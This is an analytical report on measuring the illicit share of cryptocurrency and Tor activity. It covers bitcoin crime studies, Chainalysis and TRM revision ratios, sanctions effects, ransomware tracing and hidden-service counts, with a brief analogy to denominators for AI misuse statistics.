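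Illegal services, scams and gambling together received less than 3% of real volume at the end of 2020. The 2022 revision instead reports a decline from about 4% at the start of 2015 to under 0.4% by the middle of 2021. Some of that decline may reflect delays in identifying new markets, since nobody can label a market until they have found its addresses.

Makarov and Schoar also estimate how much money went to each type of service in 2020:

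| Recipient | Net inflow in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Darknet markets and services | over $1.6 billion |
| Scams | about $550 million |
| Identified ransom payments | about $16 million |
| Gambling sites | about $1.7 billion |
| Mixers | about $1.4 billion |

The first three rows add up to about $2.2 billion, and in slides about the study Makarov and Schoar put illegal transactions at about $2.4 billion. Including gambling raises the table's total to $3.9 billion, and including mixers as well raises it to $5.3 billion, so the definition of misuse alone can more than double the amount.

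Apart from the inclusion of gambling, the under-3% figure is more likely to be too low than too high. It covers money sent to illegal services but not money coming out of them. When a drug vendor withdraws earnings from a market and sells them on an exchange, that transfer counts as exchange volume. The figure also leaves out crimes between unidentified people. About a fifth of real volume had no visible link to exchanges or trading desks, and most of it went to unnamed clusters. If all of that volume were criminal, which is very unlikely, the illegal share would rise to around 20%.

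### Objections to the 46% figure

Makarov and Schoar give two reasons why their result differs so much from that of Foley and colleagues. One is that the studies use different denominators. Foley and colleagues excluded exchanges to measure only trade in goods and services. Exchanges account for most of bitcoin's volume, so excluding them makes every other use a much larger share of what remains.

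The choice makes sense for a study of payments, but people who repeat the result tend to leave out the restriction, as *Crypto Capture of Foreign Aid* does.

Keeping exchanges in the denominator also creates problems. About a third of the bitcoins that exchanges receive on the ledger come from other exchanges or likely trading desks. Many of these transfers probably come from traders who buy bitcoin where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. *Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* (2025) calls such flows structural because they keep prices aligned across platforms. They are lawful use of a sort, but a few traders can greatly enlarge the denominator by sending the same coins back and forth. The denominator also omits trades recorded only on an exchange's own books. Makarov and Schoar found that this off-ledger volume, measured on 17 exchanges, was somewhat larger than exchange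 volume on the ledger. Including it might reduce the illegal share by another third or more.

Their other objection is that Foley and colleagues counted pass-through addresses as illegal users. Suppose a vendor withdraws coins from a darknet market and moves them through four new addresses, A, B, C and D, to an exchange. The network method would handle them as follows:

1. A received coins from the market, so it is in the seed sample.
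2. B starts in the legal community and has two transactions, one with A and one with C. Half of its transactions are therefore with its own community. That community has more than half of all transactions, so the algorithm moves B to the illegal side.
3. C is now in the position that B was in, and moves too.
4. D's only other transaction was with the exchange, which the researchers have removed. All of D's remaining activity is with C, so D moves as well.

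One withdrawal has become four illegal users and four illegal transactions, each for the full amount.

Foley and colleagues removed payments of change, but if they recognised change by its return to the payer's own cluster, they would have missed peeling chains, where each new address looks like a new owner. A link in such a chain typically receives money once and pays it out twice, to a payee and to the next link, so it has three transactions with three counterparties. The median user in their data also has three transactions with three counterparties, all within about a month. Many casual users would fit that description too, so this is only a hint that many of the 106 million "users" were links in chains.

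This objection is stronger against the dollar estimate than against the percentage. Counting the same money several times always inflates the dollar total, but it inflates the illegal share only if illegal money passes through more addresses than lawful money, and mining pools and exchanges also create long chains of addresses. The objection also does not apply directly to detection-controlled estimation, which uses the same clusters and seed sample but does not classify users by their trading partners.

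As evidence, Makarov and Schoar trace the money around Hydra, a large Russian darknet market. Between January 2020 and June 2021, Hydra received 147,620 bitcoins from 514,855 clusters. The exchange Coinbase sent only 196 bitcoins directly to Hydra but sent 530,000 to clusters that dealt with it, mostly through short-lived clusters. Those 530,000 bitcoins are about 3.6 times everything Hydra received, so most of them can't have been spent there. Counting all the money handled by a market's trading partners is therefore misleading. The Hydra data don't show whether lawful payments pass through fewer addresses.

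### An illustrative reconciliation

The published totals allow a rough calculation of how much each choice matters. Foley and colleagues attribute about 280 million transactions to illegal users, counting both sides of each payment. Halving this gives 140 million out of 302.8 million payments.

| Calculation | Illegal share |
|---|---|
| Payments without exchanges: 140 million of 302.8 million | 46% |
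| The same, with 88.4 million exchange transactions restored: 140 million of 391.2 million | 36% |
| Dollar value instead of number of payments, again without exchanges | 23% |
| Dollar value, if non-exchange use is a fifth of all volume: 23% of 20% | 4.6% |
| Makarov and Schoar's count, including gambling | under 3% |

Adding exchange transactions back in makes a modest difference to the number of payments but a very large one to their value, partly because exchange transfers tend to be large and partly because Makarov and Schoar recognise many more of them. Both steps assume that no exchange transaction is illegal, which is too generous because criminals use exchanges to cash out.

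*Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* attributes the gap between the two studies to identifying the parties more finely and removing spurious transactions. Both matter, but in this calculation most of the gap comes from measuring dollars instead of payments, which halves the share, and from including exchange volume, which then divides it by five, to 4.6%. Getting from there to 3% requires only a further reduction of about a third.

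The calculation is only illustrative because it combines figures from different periods and definitions. Foley and colleagues cover 2009 to April 2017, while Makarov and Schoar's shares run from 2015 to May 2021. (The 46% is the average for Foley and colleagues' whole period, although the 2022 revision describes it as the figure for 2015.) Foley and colleagues count everything an illegal user does, whereas Makarov and Schoar count only what named services receive. The data behind the 23% still contained pass-through transfers, but the data behind the 20% did not.

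The dollar amounts are much harder to reconcile. Foley and colleagues' $76 billion a year is about 35 times the $2.2 billion that Makarov and Schoar traced to darknet markets, scams and ransoms in 2020. Spurious volume could explain much of the gap. If Foley and colleagues removed all internal volume but no pass-through volume, only about 15% of what they counted, or about $11 billion, would be real. The remaining fivefold gap would have to come from crimes that Makarov and Schoar could not identify, lawful spending by people Foley and colleagues classed as illegal users, and changes between 2017 and 2020.

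The 46% figure estimates the share of payments outside exchanges that involved users classed as mainly illegal. The under-3% figure estimates the share of money moving between different owners that went to known illegal services, scams and gambling sites. The second is more useful to a regulator considering a rule for all bitcoin transfers. Neither measures the share of purchases that were illegal, which would require removing both the exchange trades and the lawful purchases of supposed offenders.

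Illegal activity's small share of volume is also weaker evidence about bitcoin's price than Schoar suggests in an article from MIT Sloan, where she argues that illegal demand cannot be supporting the price because it is such a tiny fraction of activity. A trader who moves one bitcoin between exchanges 50 times adds 50 bitcoins to the volume, while someone who keeps one for a year to buy drugs with adds only one, though each takes one bitcoin off the market. To judge how far illegal demand supports the price, one would need to know how many bitcoins criminals hold.

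### Choosing a denominator for AI

The misuse share of an AI service can vary just as much, depending on whether one counts users or conversations. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, ten of whom run scams. Each scammer has 200 conversations a month, all about scams, and each of the other users has 20. The scammers are 1% of users but account for about 9% of conversations.

Providers often measure use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose a scam conversation takes 1,000 tokens and a lawful one takes 2,000, and a few of the lawful users also run coding agents that use another billion tokens. Scams then account for 0.2% of tokens. If the scammers all use the free version, they account for none of the paid tasks.

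Coding agents affect this calculation much as exchanges affect the bitcoin estimates. Removing their tokens, on the grounds that the question is about conversations, raises the scam share from 0.2% to about 5%. Agents can also create something like a peeling chain. If the provider counts calls, an agent that calls a model 300 times to finish one job will appear as 300 uses.

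## Annual counts of addresses tied to crime

For a single study, Makarov and Schoar added up the money reaching known illegal services. Chainalysis and its competitor TRM Labs calculate similar totals every year across many cryptocurrencies. Both revise their past totals, so their reports also show how much early estimates tend to change.

### What the firms count

Each firm starts with addresses it has attributed to somebody in an illicit category, such as darknet markets, scams, ransomware gangs and parties under sanctions. It adds up the dollar value of everything those addresses received in a calendar year, plus the value of coins stolen in hacks. Chainalysis' *The 2024 Crypto Crime Report* (2024) has a list of what stays out:

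- money sent to addresses that the firm has not yet identified as illicit
- laundering, meaning what criminals do with the money after receiving it
- crime that began off the blockchain, such as a street dealer turning cash into cryptocurrency, unless a customer reports the case
- platforms accused of fraud, until a court convicts
- suspected market manipulation

TRM follows similar rules on five blockchains, according to TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026).

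Leaving out laundering keeps the firms from counting the same money at every step, but it also removes a lot of criminal use from the numerator. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that more than $82 billion was laundered in 2025, equal to more than half of the firm's total for illicit receipts that year.

Both firms call their totals lower bounds because of these exclusions. But the totals also include some legal activity by ordinary customers of sanctioned exchanges, so they are not strictly lower bounds. Chainalysis has also loosened its standard of proof. It used to require documents tying an address to an illicit party, but Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) adds suspected addresses for some types of crime. The firm identifies these from patterns on the ledger and rates its confidence from "likely"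 to "almost certain". This improves coverage, the fraction of actual misuse that a method detects, but risks more false positives.

### First figures and later ones

Chainalysis' *The 2022 Crypto Crime Report* (2022) put illicit receipts for 2021 at $14 billion. *The 2023 Crypto Crime Report* (2023) raised that figure to $18.1 billion, mostly because Chainalysis had discovered more scams. Each later edition also raised the previous year's total. The most recent revision, for 2024, is in Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*.

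| Year of activity | Total, first published | Total, a year later | Share, first published | Share, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | $7.8bn | 0.34% | 0.62% |
| 2021 | $14.0bn | $18.1bn | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| 2022 | $20.6bn | $39.6bn | 0.24% | 0.42% |
| 2023 | $24.2bn | $46.1bn | 0.34% | 0.61% |
| 2024 | $40.9bn | $57.2bn | 0.14% | – |

The share for 2021 fell although the total rose. Chainalysis explains that it had begun to cover more blockchains, which enlarged the denominator. If the numerator grew by 29%, as the total did, the denominator must have grown by about 60%. In the same edition, the share for 2019 also fell from 3.37% to 1.90%, and the share for 2020, which had just risen to 0.62%, fell below 0.5%.

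Revisions continue after the first year. Chainalysis's total for 2020 went from $7.8 billion in the 2022 edition to $8.4 billion in the 2023 edition, and Torpey puts it at about $11 billion in the latest data. TRM's figures, some of them from TRM Labs' *Category deep-dive*, an excerpt from its 2025 report, have moved at least as much:

| Year of activity | Early 2024 edition | Early 2025 edition | January 2026 edition |
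|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $49.6bn | $56.6bn | $75.4bn |
| 2023 | $34.8bn | $58.7bn | $73.3bn |
| 2024 | – | $44.7bn | $64.5bn |
| 2025 | – | – | $158bn |

These revisions can reverse a trend. In TRM's early 2024 edition, illicit volume fell by 30% between 2022 and 2023. The same change was a 4% rise in the next edition and a 3% fall in the 2026 edition. Chainalysis reported a drop in illicit receipts for 2023 and again for 2024, but its later figure for each year was higher than the previous year's figure in the original comparison.

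A new figure isn't comparable with one that has already had a year or more of additions. Figures of the same age give a more consistent picture. Chainalysis's first-published totals rose every year from 2021 to 2024, and so did its totals after one revision. TRM describes 2025 as the end of a multi-year decline, from $85.9 billion in 2021 to $64.5 billion in 2024. Some or all of that decline may disappear, because the 2021 figure has had four years of additions and the 2024 figure only one.

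### A correction for late detection

Let F be the first total for a year and R the total one year later. The revision ratio is

r = R / F

For Chainalysis, r was 1.29 for 2021, 1.92 for 2022, 1.90 for 2023 and 1.40 for 2024. Their geometric mean, which suits ratios because ratios combine by multiplication, is 1.60.

Late detection explains only part of this. The revised total for 2022 includes $8.7 billion that creditors claimed from FTX, an exchange that collapsed that year. Chainalysis had left FTX out until a jury convicted its former chief executive of fraud. The sum does not come from the blockchain, which cannot show which movements of customers' money were illegitimate. Without the FTX claims, the ratio for 2022 is 1.50 and the mean is 1.51. Even the lower ratio partly reflects a wider definition, because Chainalysis also began counting services in sanctioned countries. The revision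 for 2023 includes the newly added suspected addresses, and much of the revision came from organisations such as Huione, a marketplace whose vendors sold laundering and scam technology.

Ransomware is a cleaner test because what counts as a ransom payment has changed little. Chainalysis raised its ransomware total for 2022 from $457 million to $567 million, a ratio of 1.24, and its total for 2023 from just over $1 billion to $1.25 billion, a ratio of at most 1.25. The 2021 ratio for all crime, which came mostly from newly found scams, was not much higher at 1.29.

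That suggests multiplying the first total by about 1.5 to predict what Chainalysis will publish a year from now, with a range of at least 1.3 to 1.9, since the firm's definitions will probably keep changing. A multiplier of about 1.25 or 1.3 would allow for late detection under a fixed definition. Four ratios are too few to give a precise range for either multiplier.

A share needs one more term. If the denominator grows by a factor d between editions, then

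revised share = first share × r / d

For 2022 and 2023, d was about 1.1, so the share rose nearly as much as the total. For 2021, d was about 1.6, and the share fell. Late detection can be estimated from past revisions, but a firm's decision to cover more blockchains is much harder to predict.

Chainalysis made a projection of this kind in February 2025. Its first total for 2024 was $40.9 billion, and it noted that its estimates had grown by an average of 25% between annual reports since 2020. Growth at that rate would bring the total to $51.1 billion, so the firm wrote that 2024 could pass $51 billion. A year later, its revised total for 2024 was $57.2 billion. The total had passed $51 billion, as the firm said it could, but $51.1 billion was 11% too low as a point estimate.

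The 25% looks small compared with the first-year revisions then available, which were 29%, 92% and 90%. Chainalysis calculated it from a series that included suspected addresses, and later revisions of older years may have pulled the average down. It still did better than the obvious alternative, the geometric mean of those three revisions, which would have predicted about $69 billion, 20% too high. TRM reasoned from a single year. After its figure for 2023 rose by 69%, it wrote that 2024 might pass $75 billion if the same happened again, but its next figure was $64.5 billion.

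### Crime that no edition includes

A revision ratio reflects only the crime that a firm eventually finds. If the first total is 60% of the revised one, it covers at most about 60% of all crime, and possibly far less. To measure coverage properly, someone has to find a crime for which nearly every payment is visible, then check how many of those payments the usual methods would have caught.

Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023), in *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, did this for one kind of ransomware, after testing how much the choice of method matters. They reviewed 12 earlier studies of criminals' bitcoin revenue and found that all followed the same outline. Researchers start from seed addresses known to have received victims' payments. They may add other addresses that seem to have the same owner and filter out deposits that don't look like payments from victims. Then they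 convert what's left to dollars.

The researchers built a tool that could run different versions of this procedure on the same data. They tried 15 versions on CryptoLocker, a ransomware family whose revenue earlier studies had put at anything from $310,000 to $1.1 million. Some of the results from one set of four seed addresses were:

| Deposits counted | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|
| All deposits to the four addresses | $11.4 million |
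| Only those matching the known ransom amounts and dates | $15,000 |
| All deposits to the clusters containing the four addresses | $26.4 billion |
| The same, without expanding from exchange wallets | $12.0 million |
| The same, and only deposits matching the ransom amounts and dates | $313,000 |

The $26.4 billion comes from two bad seeds. One was a customer's wallet at the exchange BTC-e. The exchange holds the private keys for its customers' wallets, so the shared-input rule added a huge number of other people's addresses. The other seed was in an enormous false cluster that had formed around an address whose private key was an empty string. Gomez and colleagues doubt that either seed was connected to CryptoLocker. When they used only the remaining two seeds, the strictest filters gave almost the same estimate as in the last row, about $305,000 to $310,000. Good filters can therefore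 correct for bad seeds, at least when the ransom amounts are known.

For a larger test, the researchers gathered 8,816 addresses that had received money from six kinds of cybercrime. Removing transfers between addresses already in the set cut the total by 76%, from about 172,000 bitcoins to 41,000, because criminals had moved the same coins from one of their addresses to another. Missing a few exchange wallets caused an even larger error. The estimate for giveaway scams, in which a scammer promises to send back more than the victim pays, fell from $6.1 billion to $12.2 million after the researchers recognised some further exchange wallets among the seed addresses. These results show that a method can overstate revenue by a factor of hundreds, although people often assume that counts of this kind must be too low.

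To measure coverage, Gomez and colleagues turned to DeadBolt, ransomware that attacked storage devices connected to the internet. It gave nearly every victim a separate payment address, so finding one did not lead to the others. But its operators sent the decryption key to each paying victim through the blockchain, in a tiny transaction of 0.0000546 bitcoins to the address that had received the ransom. The researchers used this as follows:

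1. They collected 4,997 payment addresses from two services that scan the internet for exposed devices. Only 34 of the addresses had received a ransom that was still on the ledger, and the ransoms came to about $63,000.
2. They looked up who had sent the decryption keys to known victims. All the keys came from two addresses.
3. They followed every other key sent from those two addresses, which led them to more than 2,400 payment addresses that the scanners had missed.
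4. They searched more than 15 months of bitcoin transactions for others with the same format and found a third address sending keys, with 18 more payment addresses.

The ransoms now came to $2.47 million, 39 times the first estimate. The researchers checked their final data against 155 keys that Dutch police had tricked DeadBolt into releasing without keeping the ransoms. All 155 appeared, so the count was probably close to complete.

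The factor of 39 can't be used to correct Chainalysis's totals, because DeadBolt was a small operation that extorted about a thousand dollars at a time, whereas large ransoms attract investigators, and commercial firms can learn of addresses from customers and police. But coverage may be even worse for other criminals. The researchers had one known address for the median group in their data, and three for DarkSide, a gang that reportedly had at least 90 victims in the United States. The shared-input rule added no addresses for 40% of the 141 groups they studied, apparently because many criminals avoid combining their payments.

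### How sanctions create misuse in the statistics

A change in the law can increase the count even if nobody changes what they do. In April 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a Russian exchange that ransomware gangs had used to launder money. In the 60 days before the sanctions, 6.1% of the money arriving at Garantex came from addresses that Chainalysis considered illicit, and another 16.1% came from risky sources such as gambling services. That was high for an exchange, where the average was 0.3%, but most of the money had no visible link to crime.

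After the Treasury sanctioned Garantex, Chainalysis counted all of the exchange's transactions as illicit. Grauer, the firm's head of research, explained that the Treasury had previously listed the addresses of particular offenders but began to sanction whole platforms in 2021, and the firm then counted every transaction those platforms made (OODA Loop, 2023). Garantex stayed open because Russia does not enforce US sanctions, and its receipts grew from about $620 million a month to $1.3 billion. If 6.1% of that was still criminal, the statistics recorded $1.3 billion a month when the criminal part was about $80 million. In a note to its chart, Chainalysis acknowledges that most of the activity was probably Russians using a Russian exchange.

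Suppose a service receives W in a year, of which a fraction q is criminal. Sanctioning the service moves (1 − q)W from legitimate use L to misuse M. Total use does not change, so the misuse share rises by (1 − q)W / (M + L).

This had a large effect on the figures for 2022. Chainalysis first reported a record $20.6 billion for that year, of which sanctioned parties accounted for 43%, or about $8.9 billion. The firm put the increase in sanctions-related volume at 152,844%, which implies that the previous year's amount was less than $6 million. In an early version, quoted in City AM's *Illicit transaction volume in crypto hit ATH in 2022*, the increase was 10,012,224%, which implies less than $100,000. Growth rates from a base this small mean very little. Excluding sanctioned parties, the 2022 total was about $11.7 billion, 16% less than the first total for 2021.

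Chainalysis then widened the category to include services in sanctioned countries, regardless of who used them. Sanctioned parties and countries together accounted for $14.9 billion, or 61.5%, of its first total for 2023. The firm noted that this included activity by ordinary users who lived in those countries.

Designations can also be reversed. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer, in August 2022 and lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after a US appeals court decision. A lawful user's deposit was therefore forbidden between those dates but permitted before and after. About a third of the money entering the mixer before the designation had come from illicit addresses.

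Compliance officers still need a count of all such transfers, because an American exchange that deals with Garantex risks fines and prosecution whatever the individual customer is doing. The total is misleading only when people read it as a measure of fraud, theft or drug dealing.

The totals for 2025 depend even more heavily on sanctions. Chainalysis counted at least $154 billion in illicit receipts and TRM counted $158 billion, each well over double the firm's revised figure for 2024. Asia Times reports that $104 billion of Chainalysis's total went to sanctioned entities. According to Chainalysis's *Crypto Sanctions* (2026), sanctions-related volume grew by 694%, which implies about $13 billion in 2024. Without that volume, Chainalysis's totals are about $44 billion for 2024 and $50 billion for 2025, an increase of 13%. The underlying growth was probably somewhat larger, because the 2025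 figure has not yet been revised.

One token, A7A5, accounts for most of the jump. It is a stablecoin pegged to the Russian ruble, and Russian businesses can use it to make payments abroad without using dollars. Torpey, using Chainalysis's figures, gives its 2025 volume as $93.3 billion. TRM puts it at $72 billion, out of $93 billion for all sanctioned parties and countries. TRM also associates $39 billion with the wallets of A7, the Russian payment network behind the token. The $72 billion and $39 billion must overlap, since they add up to more than $93 billion.

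TRM counts all of A7A5's volume as illicit but states that some of it is trade that the Russian state supports, not sanctions evasion. The firm attributes the growth in its sanctions figure largely to new designations of big organisations and to newly identified addresses of those already under sanctions. The two firms' figures for A7A5 differ by about 30%. Measuring the token's volume doesn't require finding hidden criminals, because the token is known and its transfers are on public ledgers, so the gap probably comes from how each firm decides which transfers to count.

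The correction for late detection should not apply to this part of the total, because investigators do not need a year to discover a token they already follow. They may still discover more wallets belonging to sanctioned parties, but the correction makes more sense for the other $50 billion or so.

### Changing the denominator

Until January 2026, TRM calculated its misuse share by dividing by its estimate of total transaction volume, which was $10.6 trillion for 2024. The denominator now includes only activity involving known services, known wallets and clusters that behave like services. This removes much of the spurious volume that Makarov and Schoar found in bitcoin, along with high-frequency trading. It also removes some genuine payments between private individuals, but TRM accepts this loss to get a more precise figure.

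TRM also introduced a ratio that compares illicit receipts with the money leaving exchanges and similar services. Suppose customers withdraw $100 from exchanges, and traders pass it around until the ledger has recorded $1,000 of transfers. If $10 of those transfers went to a scammer, the scammer received 1% of the volume but an amount equal to 10% of the withdrawals. TRM argues that the 10% figure is more informative because criminals need money they can spend, and extra trading does not create more of it.

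| Year | Share as published in early 2025 | Share of attributed volume, new method | Compared with money leaving exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| 2024 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| 2025 | – | 1.2% | 2.7% |

By the method in TRM's 2026 report, the misuse share fell slightly, from 1.3% in 2024 to 1.2% in 2025. TRM's 2025 report had put the 2024 share at 0.4%, so comparing the 0.4% and 1.2% figures wrongly suggests that the share tripled in a year. The 2024 figure rose from 0.4% to 1.3% because TRM revised illicit receipts up by 44% and the denominator shrank by about half, to roughly $5 trillion.

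The narrower volume is reasonable for measuring payments between different owners. The comparison with withdrawals is harder to interpret because illicit receipts aren't a subset of withdrawals. If a scammer receives $10 and spends it on stolen card numbers, illicit addresses have received $20, although only $10 left an exchange. Money can also reach criminals from wallets that haven't used an exchange for years. TRM cautions that withdrawals don't capture all the money available and that some of them aren't new money.

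In its 2022 report, Chainalysis gave the illicit share of cryptocurrency transaction volume for 2021 as 0.15%, but its totals of $14 billion illicit and $15.8 trillion overall give only 0.09%. The numbers fit much better if the share also includes money leaving illicit addresses. Adding the $8.6 billion that those addresses sent on to exchanges and other services gives 0.14%. The same calculation for 2020 gives 0.61%, against a published 0.62%.

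Chainalysis revised the 2020 share from 0.34% to 0.62% and presents the increase as an example of late detection. The revised data give 0.33%, almost the same as the original share, when only what illicit addresses received is counted. If the earlier edition counted only receipts, the change in what the share measures could explain the entire increase. That is a reason to derive the correction from the dollar totals.

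The 0.14% for 2024 is also doubtful. In the 2025 edition, Chainalysis narrowed its denominator to transactions with at least one identified party and dropped transfers between personal wallets. A smaller denominator should raise the share, but the share fell from 0.61% to 0.14%, while the illicit total fell by only 11%. For both percentages to be right, total volume must have almost quadrupled in a year, but TRM estimated that it grew by 56%. So most of the apparent fall probably comes from how Chainalysis measured total volume in each year.

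### Incentives and accuracy

Chainalysis's website, which carries its *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026), advertises products for police, national security agencies, exchanges and banks. TRM has a similar list of customers. A large amount of crime helps sell software for investigating it, and a small share of crime reassures cryptocurrency companies and their regulators. The headline of Chainalysis's report on 2021 announced both an all-time high in the value of crime and an all-time low in its share, and both statements were correct on the data it had.

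The same report makes a less defensible comparison between laundering at 0.05% of cryptocurrency transaction volume and a United Nations estimate that laundering of ordinary money is as much as 5% of world GDP. GDP counts only final goods and services, whereas transaction volume counts the same money each time it moves, so comparing the two percentages doesn't establish which kind of money criminals launder more. A commentator for Thomson Reuters accuses the cryptocurrency industry of picking low figures to argue that crypto crime hardly exists, although the firms' reports now attach caveats to nearly all such figures.

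The firms' record shows no consistent bias toward higher or lower figures. Adding blockchains lowered Chainalysis's estimate of the criminal share, while changing the denominator raised TRM's. Both firms warn readers to expect revisions and print old figures beside new ones, which lets outsiders calculate revision ratios. Customers also have reason to want accurate labels, since an exchange that trusts a wrong one may turn away a lawful client.

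Outsiders can do little to check the labels because the firms' databases are proprietary. Chainalysis's confidence ratings for suspected addresses are not measured error rates. A 2018 ransomware study that Gomez and colleagues reviewed suggests that the labels may have been incomplete. Its researchers had access to Chainalysis's labels and planned to use them to keep only payments from exchanges, where most victims would buy their bitcoin. They dropped the filter because they worried that the labels covered too few exchanges. Coverage may have improved a great deal since. Gomez and colleagues' own experiments test counting methods, not the accuracy of either firm's database.

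Comparing the two firms' totals is a partial substitute. When both published a total for the same year at the same time, TRM's was always higher, by 44% for 2023 in the early 2024 editions but by only 3% for 2025. The recent agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because both firms take their largest category from the same public sanctions lists and would share any error in treating everything on those lists as criminal. They differ much more on 2021, for which TRM now estimates illicit receipts of $85.9 billion and Chainalysis estimated $18.1 billion in its 2023 edition. Even if Chainalysis has since doubled its figure, TRM's is still more than twice as large.

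## Counts of sites, files and messages on earlier networks

The illegal share of bitcoin use fell after 2015 as lawful users arrived. If most technologies follow that path, a forecaster could assume that AI's share of misuse will also fall. Researchers have also tried to measure misuse on the Tor anonymity network, on the internet of 1995, in file sharing and in email. None of these has a ledger like bitcoin's, so researchers counted what they could reach, such as the sites a program could visit, the files on offer or the messages arriving at a spam filter.

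### What researchers can count on Tor

Tor is free software that lets people use the internet anonymously. It passes their traffic through a chain of three volunteer-run computers, called relays, so that no single relay has both the user's address and the address of the site they are visiting. Most users visit ordinary websites this way. Tor also supports hidden services, which conceal the locations of both a site and its visitors. Journalists often call these sites the dark web.

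Before visiting a hidden site, a user's Tor software looks up the site's contact details in a directory. According to *The Tor Dark Net* (Owen and Savage, 2015), the directory was spread over about 3,000 relays. Each site's entry was stored on six of them and moved to different ones every day. Someone who runs relays for long enough will therefore hold most long-lived sites' entries at some point, and can count the requests for them.

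### Counting hidden sites

Daniel Moore and Thomas Rid of King's College London counted dark-web sites for *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet* (2016). Motherboard's *Study Claims Dark Web Sites Are Most Commonly Used for Crime* describes their method. Their program started from the lists of two dark-web search engines, followed links for five weeks and found 5,205 live sites. Moore sorted 600 documents by hand to train a classifier, which then sorted the rest. They could classify 2,723 sites, and 1,547 of those (57%) were illicit.

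That percentage leaves out nearly half of the live sites. The classifier put pages with fewer than 50 words in a category called "none". The illicit share of all live sites was 30% if every unclassified site was lawful and 77% if every one was illicit. Europol (2016) refers to research showing that almost 30% of hidden services relate to illicit activity, which is probably the 1,547 illicit sites divided by all 5,205 live sites. Wrong labels matter much less than these gaps, since Moore disagreed with the classifier on two of the 50 sites he checked at random.

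A spokesperson for the Tor Project, the non-profit behind the software, objected that Moore and Rid's conclusions about the value of hidden services went beyond their results. Moore told Motherboard that they had looked at what most users could find and made no claim about everything on Tor. The Tor Project counted about 35,000 hidden addresses at the time, some of which belonged to chat servers and other services that aren't websites.

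Copies also inflate counts, since a drug market with ten addresses counts as ten sites unless somebody removes the duplicates. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela, Pastrana Portillo and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Snorkeling in dark waters*, crawled more than 25,000 hidden sites and found that about 82% of the landing pages were copies or near-copies of others. After removing the duplicates, they linked 74.4% of the remaining sites to cybercrime. But they had chosen their starting points by searching for words common on underground forums, to find such sites, so the difference between 57% in 2016 and 74% in 2025 is not evidence that the illicit share rose.

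Counts of sites with child sexual abuse material vary even more. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (2024) lists a 2013 survey that found such material on 17.6% of 1,171 hidden services, and a 2014 estimate that works out at around 8%. Owen and Savage put the share at 2% in 2015, and the 2024 study itself found about a fifth. The researchers used different samples and definitions, so these figures don't reliably show a steep fall followed by a tenfold rise.

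### Counting look-ups

Owen and Savage also measured demand. They ran 40 relays for six months and recorded every directory entry and look-up that reached them. They saw about 80,000 hidden services, with around 45,000 online on a typical day. Toward the end, they spent a month downloading text from the sites still up and sorted the sites by hand. Drug sites were the largest category. Abuse sites made up only 2% of sites but received more than 80% of the look-ups.

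The gap between supply and use comes down to one ratio. Let a be the fraction of sites in some category, and k the average number of look-ups for a site in that category divided by the average for any other site. Then

share of look-ups = ak / (ak + 1 − a)

When a is 2% and the share of look-ups is 80%, k is about 200. A count of sites is a good estimate of use only if k is close to 1, and a crawl of the sites cannot measure k.

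Owen presented the results at a conference in December 2014, and the Tor Project replied the same day. In *Tor: 80 percent of ??? percent of 1-2 percent abusive*, the developer Nick Mathewson posted a statement from Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders. Dingledine pointed out that most of the sites had disappeared before Owen looked at their contents. The 80% applies only to look-ups for sites that survived, so it might be high because abuse sites last longer than others. In *The darknet's smaller than we thought*, Owenson, Cortes and Lewman also blame short-lived sites for inaccurate estimates of how many hidden sites exist.

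Owen and Savage's data on vanished sites support part of this objection. Four dead addresses that had belonged to a botnet, a network of infected computers under one operator's control, were each still getting between 250,000 and 680,000 requests a day. Together they got about 2 million, nearly 12 times as many as the busiest abuse site listed. The 80% figure excludes these requests because there was no longer a site to classify. Including them would make abuse sites' share of look-ups much smaller. Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of what people want to see, since infected computers made the requests automatically.

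Machines may also have made some of the requests for abuse sites. Fabio Pietrosanti, who helped to run a gateway to Tor, suggested in a comment on Mathewson's post that police and child-protection agencies were making them. He supposed that one agency in each of 25 countries was scanning the sites around the clock. The busiest abuse site received 168,152 requests a day, so each agency would have had to look it up every 13 seconds to account for them all. Owen and Savage argue that a scanner would normally make one request a day, because Tor software stores an entry after looking it up. A program that restarted Tor before every visit would make far more, but such programs seem unlikely to have produced most of the traffic.

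Mathewson's reply, *Some thoughts on Hidden Services*, gives a stronger reason not to read the 80% as a share of people. A person who spends hours on one site makes about one look-up, while a person who glances at 100 sites makes about 100. Mathewson imagines 1,000 people who use hidden services to chat once a day, 100 who buy Cuban cigars twice a month and ten who spend hours every day on dozens of conspiracy sites. If each chatter looks up one site a day, each cigar buyer one site per purchase and each conspiracy theorist 40 sites a day, the ten conspiracy theorists make 28% of the look-ups, though they are only 0.9% of the users. Their share of look-ups would be higher still if their favourite sites were often offline, because a bug made older versions of Tor repeat failed requests many times.

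Later measurements confirm that look-ups are a poor guide to human activity. Mani, Wilson-Brown and colleagues ran 16 Tor relays that added random noise to their counts to protect users (*Understanding Tor Usage with Privacy-Preserving Measurement*, 2018). They estimated that Tor handled 134 million look-ups of hidden services a day and that 90.9% of these failed, usually because the address looked up had no entry. They suspect that botnets, or scanners working from old lists of addresses, caused the failures.

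Paju, Abdullah and Nurmi (2026), in *Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots*, tried to separate people from machines. In March and April 2025 they set up eight kinds of fake forum, including ones about abuse, violence and drugs and one with no clear subject. They placed links to the forums in the results of Ahmia, a search engine for Tor. Visitors could see a forum's theme only after solving a puzzle designed to stop bots. Only 7.8% of 219,173 visits led to a solved puzzle. As expected, the eight themes received roughly equal numbers of solved puzzles, but visitors made 2,504 attempts to register or log in at the abuse forum and only 228 at the drug forum.

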